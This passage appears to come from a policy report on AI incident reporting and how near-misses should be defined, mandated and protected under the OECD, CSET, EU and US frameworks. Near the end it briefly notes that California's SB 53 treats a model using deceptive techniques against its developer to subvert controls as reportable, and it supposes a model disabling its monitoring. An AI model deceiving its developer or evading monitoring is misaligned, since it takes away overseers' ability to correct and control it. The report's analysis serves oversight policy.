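So many low ratings can also make a ranking misleading. Giudici and colleagues ranked the types of harm by how unevenly their ratings were spread across the levels, and environmental harm came first because most of its ratings are at the bottom of the scale. They suggest that highly ranked types may deserve closer attention, but warn that a high rank does not mean greater severity. The warning matters more here, because environmental harm came last on their measure of how far ratings lean towards the severe end.

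## Near-misses in incident reporting policy

Companies that run AI systems are more likely than journalists to know about near-misses, and a government could require them to report what they know. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed a US reporting system with three channels. Regulations would require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Individuals and groups not covered by those rules could report voluntarily under published guidelines. A third channel, "citizen reporting", would take cases from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

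Dixon and Frase wanted all three kinds of reporting (mandatory, voluntary and citizen) because other sectors had problems when they relied on fewer. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government had begun to replace voluntary standards with mandates in some areas. The AIID and AIAAIC, the only two databases trying to collect AI harms of every kind, relied on citizen reports and classified them differently. Dixon and Frase also recommended a single set of minimum federal requirements, which agencies could adapt to their own fields, and an independent board to investigate significant incidents. They left which events to report for a second paper.

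### The 2025 template

CSET published that paper in January 2025 as a template for mandatory reports. Companies would have to report incidents and near-misses, but Dixon and Frase thought voluntary reporting was more suitable for hazards (unsafe conditions).

The template asks whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, and asks about severity in a separate part of the form. It lists seven severity factors:

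- how acutely the harm affected people
- how long it lasted
- how often they experienced it
- how many people it affected
- whether it fell disproportionately on some of them
- whether they could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output
- whether anyone can restore them to at least their earlier position

Dixon and Frase did not combine these into a rating, which they thought needed more research.

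The form separates the two scales, but its severity factors fit near-misses badly because most of them describe harm that people suffered. A company reporting a car that narrowly missed a family could enter zero for the number of people affected, or it could estimate what a collision would have done. If two companies chose differently, nobody could compare their reports. A regulator adopting the template would need to tell companies which method to use.

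Dixon and Frase examined twelve databases and documents, including CSET's 2023 framework, and preferred an OECD list of seven types of harm: physical, environmental, economic or financial, reputational, public interest, human and fundamental rights, and psychological. They accepted that CSET's division of harm into tangible and intangible was more flexible, which helps when new kinds of harm appear or local norms differ. But they thought a new reporting system needed more descriptive categories so that regulators and researchers could analyse many reports together. One of their examples is a facial recognition system that disproportionately misidentifies women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers as likely shoplifters. This can violate the shoppers' rights, distress them and cost them money. CSET's division would class the first two harms together as intangible.

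The template also allows near-misses for harms that CSET's taxonomy for the AIID does not divide into levels. Suppose that the day before a benefits algorithm is due to reject its first applicants, city staff discover that it discriminates against immigrants. Under the 2025 definition, this is a near-miss for a rights violation. A city with full records could probably classify this case more reliably than an annotator relying on a newspaper article.

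### Should near-misses count as hazards?

Dixon and Frase took their definition of an incident from the OECD, but not its treatment of near-misses. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be:

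- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has almost the same definition, except that the system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda say that near-misses are hazards because they could have led to an incident. They thank Frase, then at CSET, for feedback on the paper, but this doesn't show that the definitions came from CSET's framework.

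Dixon and Frase distinguish near-misses from hazards because a near-miss has already happened, whereas a hazard is an accident "waiting to happen". This matters for a legal duty to report because a company can usually say when a near-miss occurred and who or what prevented the harm, and a deadline can run from the day the company found out. A weakness such as snow-blindness in self-driving cars may last for years without any obvious day on which to report it. Dixon and Frase also consider such weaknesses less urgent and fear that requiring reports of them would overwhelm the reporting system.

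Their formal definitions do not clearly separate near-misses from hazards. They kept the OECD's wording for hazards, which covers events as well as circumstances, so their example of a car driving through an empty junction fits both definitions. It counts as a near-miss rather than a hazard only because of the accompanying explanation. That might be enough for a policy paper, but a company's lawyers would look for the distinction in the definitions themselves.

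Merging near-misses with hazards means that classifiers don't have to judge how close a case came to causing harm. They need only decide whether harm occurred and, if not, whether it plausibly could. The disadvantage is that a rise in the number of hazards could mean more near-misses or just more published warnings.

The OECD's own monitor has no category for near-misses. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models classify each article about an event, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe only a danger and the third reports an injury, the event could therefore be labelled a hazard.

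The OECD's form for reporting incidents mixes the two scales more directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field, "severity", offers "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster". A factory robot that nearly kills a worker would be a serious hazard, and one that bruises a worker would be an incident, so anyone reading the list as a ranking would place the bruise above the near-death. A robot with a known and potentially fatal fault that has never endangered anyone would also be a serious hazard. CSET's influence is easier to trace here, since Perset and colleagues drew criteria from the AIID, describe CSET's taxonomy in an annex and cite it. However, the severity field uses the OECD's own definitions.

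Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm into four stages: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A hazard is a condition of the system, and it becomes a situation when the system is exposed to an outside environment. A self-driving car's poor vision in snow is a hazard, and driving the car in a snowstorm creates a situation. If the car stops just short of a lorry it failed to see, that is a near miss, and hitting the lorry is a harm event. Wei and Heim call the first two stages "issues" and the last two "incidents". Like Dixon and Frase, they group near-misses with accidents, but they also separate a fault found in the laboratory from the same fault on a public road, both of which would be issues in CSET's taxonomy.

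### The case for reporting near-misses

A near-miss often has the same causes as an accident, and sometimes only luck separates the two. Investigators can therefore learn many of the same lessons from it without anyone getting hurt. Near-misses are also more common, so a new fault may cause a near-miss before it causes an accident. And a near-miss can show what prevented the harm, which an accident cannot. If a bank employee stops a transfer to a voice-cloning scammer, other banks can learn from a report which check worked.

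It is less clear how much more common near-misses are than harm events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. That is between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. They also cite an estimate that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. These figures differ so much that they probably measure different things, and neither comes from AI. They support the claim that near-misses are plentiful, but a regulator could not use them to plan staffing.

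If there are hundreds of near-misses for every accident, reports of them could overwhelm an agency. This is a problem for Dixon and Frase, because their argument against mandatory reports of hazards also applies to near-misses. But aviation shows that a reporting system can work despite a large volume of reports. Pilots and other workers have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975, and Wei and Heim still describe it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Other systems filter reports before passing them on. For instance, national nuclear authorities send the International Atomic Energy Agency only those with lessons for other countries.

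An AI regulator could filter similarly. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. A near-miss qualifies for an alert, one step below full escalation, if it reveals a failure that could affect other systems or countries. They tested the criteria on ten cases, including a platform for AI agents that exposed its database. The harm that occurred rated only 2 to 3 on a five-level severity scale, but exploitation of the weakness could have raised it to 4 or 5, and the case met the near-miss criterion. The same framework discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues also label a near-miss, so such a filter can miss some near-misses.

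For psychological harm and other continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies monitor the rate and escalate when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. The same approach might also suit near-misses that happen every day. For example, a robotaxi company could report a sudden rise in emergency braking without describing every stop.

Vague definitions are a more serious problem because companies can exploit them. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, facing unclear rules on which documents about safety defects to hand over, denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the faults it had disputed. Some US states did not require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1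 percent in states that closed this loophole.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, similarly criticizes the OECD's phrase "could plausibly". Suppose an AI company learns that someone will use its system to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant's computers. The staff on duty may not know whether such an attack could plausibly endanger the public.

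Other industries avoid this problem by listing the events that must be reported. American nuclear operators must report certain failures of safety equipment even when no accident was close. In 2024, one operator reported that a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. Laboratories must report when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. Reports of harmless events can therefore be mandatory, although Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary and that mandates generally cover severe harm.

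A list for AI could include any red light that a self-driving car runs, with or without traffic. Nobody would then have to decide whether running a light at an empty junction was a near-miss before reporting it. But regulators can list only failures they have thought of. Ortega proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, explaining why the model poses no unacceptable threat, and then report any event that weakens a claim in the case. This would cover more kinds of failure, but it would encourage companies to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that a government agency could review the cases first.

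### Learning and accountability

Even a clear rule will not produce many reports if companies expect to be punished for them. Wei and Heim found that people and organisations commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. The problem is probably worse for near-misses, because the company may be the only one that knows about them, while someone injured in an accident may complain or sue.

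Incident reporting systems usually encourage reports by protecting the people who make them. NASA runs the aviation reporting system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

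Protecting people who report incidents may not be enough on its own. The US railway regulator copied the aviation system and also had NASA run its version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that this kind of system would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely, already resist sharing technical information and have almost no unions to help run it.

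Protecting reporters also has a drawback, because a report that nobody can use as evidence does little to hold a company responsible. Wei and Heim say that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, since the two goals often require opposite designs. Accountability has its own benefits. One study found that requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices.

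Wei and Heim therefore suggest that pursuing both goals may take separate systems. This poses a problem for the 2025 template, which puts incidents and near-misses into one mandatory channel. One solution would be to send harm events to a regulator that can issue fines, and near-misses to an investigator that cannot. The independent agency that Dixon and Frase propose might suit the investigator's role, since they model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory authority. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether a victim's lawyers could obtain the near-miss reports. If a company reported fifty near-misses, fixed nothing and then caused a death, those reports would be strong evidence that it knew of the danger.

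### What current laws require

The main American and European rules mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. The table compares four of them, as described by Mengesha et al. and Gomez et al.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Near-miss or issue? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | Generally neither | High-risk duties postponed |
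| EU code of practice | Signatories that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident" | Generally neither, on the Act's definition | Available to sign; the Act's own duty binds non-signatories too |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | Only certain deception by a model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Possibly, if a breach or loss of control counts before harm | Starts in 2027 |

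Under the EU AI Act, the harms that make an incident serious include "serious harm to a person's health". If an AI system almost cut off a city's water but an engineer intervened in time, the provider would not have to report the near-miss on this ground. Gomez and colleagues identify a partial exception for "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A company can break such a law before anyone can show how the victims were harmed. But Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers could apply this criterion in practice, because somebody would first have to work out which laws it covers and what a breach would look like in a company's data.

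Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The code of practice details a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. It also tells companies to collect and analyse data on their models after release. A company could therefore find many near-misses and weaknesses through its own monitoring without having to report them as serious incidents.

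According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a reportable incident only if it results in "death, bodily injury, or property damage". The one trigger that does not require harm is a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert controls". On CSET's scale, many such cases would be issues rather than near-misses, since a model could disable its monitoring long before it was about to injure anyone.

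Gomez and colleagues would add more triggers of this kind, including stolen model weights and help with building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer may detect a theft but be unable to find out what the thieves do next. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report smallpox, even a single case. Such triggers select cases by how bad the harm could be, not how close it came to happening. They would cover a stolen model that nobody has yet misused, but not a delivery robot that almost breaks a pedestrian's ankle.

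China's 2023 rules on generative AI set another reporting requirement that doesn't depend on harm. According to Wei and Heim, companies must report "illegal content" to the government, so a system's output can be reportable even if it hurts nobody.
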